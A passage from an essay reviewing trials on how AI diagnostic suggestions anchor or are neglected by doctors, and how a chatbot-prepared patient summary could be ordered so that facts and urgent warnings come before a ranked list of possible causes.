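Doctors gained by following the AI because it was usually right, and the researchers planted no errors. But among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, seeing it lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and raised it in 52. Doctors also spent more than ten minutes on each case and had all the facts on the screen. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies use written cases like these. It tested AI suggestions during simulated consultations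 and also found a sign of overreliance.

The order affected the AI as well as the doctors. When doctors answered first, they pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to disregard those answers, but in a sample of 58 cases its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The second opinion therefore partly repeated the first, and an independent one might have helped more. This is another reason for a chatbot to draft its list of causes without seeing the patient's theory.

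These results give a rough idea of how often a conclusion must be right to be worth stating. Let A be the doctor's score without advice, R the score with right advice and W the score with wrong advice. If the advice is right with probability p, it raises the average score when

pR + (1 − p)W > A

Suppose the physicians in Pakistan would have scored 75% without AI, as those in the US trial did. With R = 85 and W = 85 − 28 = 57, the advice helps when

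p > (75 − 57) / (85 − 57) = 0.64

The 64% figure is only an illustration, because the two trials tested different doctors and the formula counts a missed heart attack the same as any other lost mark. AMIE's first suggestion at the Boston clinic was right 56% of the time, which is below that figure, but its first three suggestions included the right diagnosis 75% of the time. A short list may therefore be better than a single diagnosis, although GPT-4's lists did not clearly help the radiologists.

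Other research supports offering possibilities early. In a randomised trial using computer-simulated patients, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) found that early suggestions made GPs' diagnoses more accurate (*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*). This may be because the doctor hasn't yet settled on an answer. But *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* raises the possibility that family physicians use a list to confirm their first idea, and feel reassured when they find it there. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* reports that physicians in another study were more likely to accept correct suggestions than to reject incorrect ones.

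Some researchers prefer the opposite order. In an essay for Time, Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a Duke University test of an AI tool that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans. The tool helped expert radiologists find subtle signs but often mistook harmless blurs for something dangerous. The Duke team, which included one of the two writers, concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully first and then use the tool as a second opinion.

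### Conclusions the patient brings

General practitioners commonly suggest a diagnosis when they refer a patient to a hospital. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, note evidence that inaccurate suggestions can cause errors in a physician's reasoning. The hospital doctor at least knows that the general practitioner, unlike a chatbot, has examined the patient.

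An AI's conclusion can still influence the appointment when the document omits it, because the patient may already believe it. In the Chinese outpatient experiment by Chen and colleagues, doctors' prescriptions and tests moved towards the chatbot's advice even without a document. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, who used an AI tool that explained its assessments of skin conditions. Persuasive explanations misled people with clinical training much less than those without it, but still misled them sometimes.

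Burtch and colleagues registered a field experiment that tests this more directly, *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026). It examines how physicians respond when patients share diagnostic suggestions during online consultations, and was due to run until February 2026.

### Why PreA's unchanged notes prove little

If PreA's reports had anchored specialists, notes on patients with a report might have differed from notes on patients without one. Tao and colleagues used 876 notes to train software to tell the two kinds apart, but it did no better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.57. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that specialists did not simply adopt what PreA wrote. Basu considers it weaker evidence than a direct record of when doctors accepted, changed or rejected PreA's diagnoses.

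In the trial, specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which the researchers chose to make copying difficult, and spent an average of 15 seconds on it. But a doctor can accept a diagnosis without copying its wording. The same specialists also saw patients with and without reports, so their own habits shaped both sets of notes. When the researchers compared diagnoses separately, they compared only how many each note contained, so a specialist who wrote "amlodipine side effect" instead of "heart failure" would still have recorded one diagnosis.

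Anchoring does most harm when the suggestion is wrong, and such cases may be too rare to show up among hundreds of notes. Suppose PreA put a wrong diagnosis first for 10% of patients, and specialists accepted half of those. Of the 576 notes in the sample from patients who had used PreA, the mistake would affect

576 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 29 notes

The researchers tested the software on a third of the notes, which would include only about ten of these. PreA's diagnoses matched the specialist's in 66.7% of cases, but this doesn't show whether the specialist followed PreA or reached the same answer independently. A better test would record each specialist's diagnosis before and after they read the report, in cases where PreA was known to be wrong.

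### When doctors dismiss good advice

Doctors can also give AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists. By one standard measure, the AI read chest X-rays better than 78% of them, but using it did not improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar's team attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's findings too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, but its uncertain advice made performance worse.

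The doctor therefore needs help telling which suggestions to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested one way to help, with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. Three other models supplied the ratings behind the lights and scores. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone.

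This result is better than most confidence displays have achieved, perhaps because the ratings came from other models. A chatbot could also have other models check its suggestions and show any disagreement. But other models may catch a mistake planted by researchers more easily than one they would all make themselves. The effect of the traffic light also can't be separated from that of the benchmark figure in this trial.

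Disclosing that AI wrote something can also lead readers to dismiss it. In a randomised experiment, 276 practising clinicians read about a physician who used no AI, used it to verify decisions, or used it as the main tool for making them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 without AI, 4.99 with AI as a check and 3.79 with AI as the main tool. They still acknowledged that AI could improve accuracy. The ratings concern a colleague's skill, so they can't show whether a doctor would ignore a correct warning that a patient brings. But they are a reason to expect some prejudice against a page headed "written by AI". Curl's reporters stopped admitting AI use when doing so drew suspicion.

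Hiding the chatbot's role would be worse, because the doctor might mistake its guesses for the patient's own account, then recognise the style and distrust the whole page. It is safer to disclose the origin and write warnings that don't depend on trust in the chatbot. A sceptical doctor may skip "AI assessment: possible stomach bleed" but would probably respond to "Haemoglobin 102 g/L; takes ibuprofen most days; has not looked for black stools", because those facts are worrying whoever wrote them down.

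### Facts first, possibilities later

A compromise is to put the facts first and a ranked list of possible causes further down, as a SOAP note does.

The trial by Everett and colleagues doesn't test this layout. Its software made the doctors who answered first write down their diagnoses before they saw the AI's, whereas a reader can look at the bottom of a printed page first. None of the trials described here recorded the order in which doctors read a document, so it is an assumption that they would read the facts before the list.

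Putting the list on the back of the page, under a plain heading, might help a little. A doctor could then turn to it only when unsure of the diagnosis, much as Rajpurkar proposes showing AI advice only when the clinician is unsure. The benefit isn't guaranteed, because the chatbot's advice may be just as uncertain as the doctor's judgment, and the radiologists did worse with uncertain advice.

An urgent warning shouldn't wait for the back of the page. At 240 words a minute, the 15 seconds that PreA's specialists spent on a report is enough for

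240 × 15 / 60 = 60 words

A busy reader probably wouldn't reach a warning in the last paragraph of a full page. They also can't be relied on to recognize the danger without one, as the doctors who missed the child's diabetic emergency show. I-PASS puts illness severity first for a similar reason.

The top line can give the danger and the facts behind it without naming a preferred diagnosis. For the 61-year-old, it might read: "Check first for bleeding: low haemoglobin, ibuprofen most days, stools not checked." This could still draw attention away from the heart, so the breathlessness and swelling should follow immediately. Doctors would learn to skip the warning if every document opened with one, so the chatbot should include it only when a delay could cause serious harm. If the patient reports black stools or severe breathlessness in the chat, the chatbot should tell them to get urgent help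 instead of preparing a page for next week's appointment.

These experiments tested doctors, not lawyers or engineers, who usually have more time to check a conclusion but have other reasons to be wary of it. A client's legal theory is best left for a private conversation with the lawyer, because an opponent may obtain the document. The engineer has to repeat the calculation before approving the beam, so the chatbot can list the loads and dimensions first and then say that the beam passes, for the engineer to compare with their own result.
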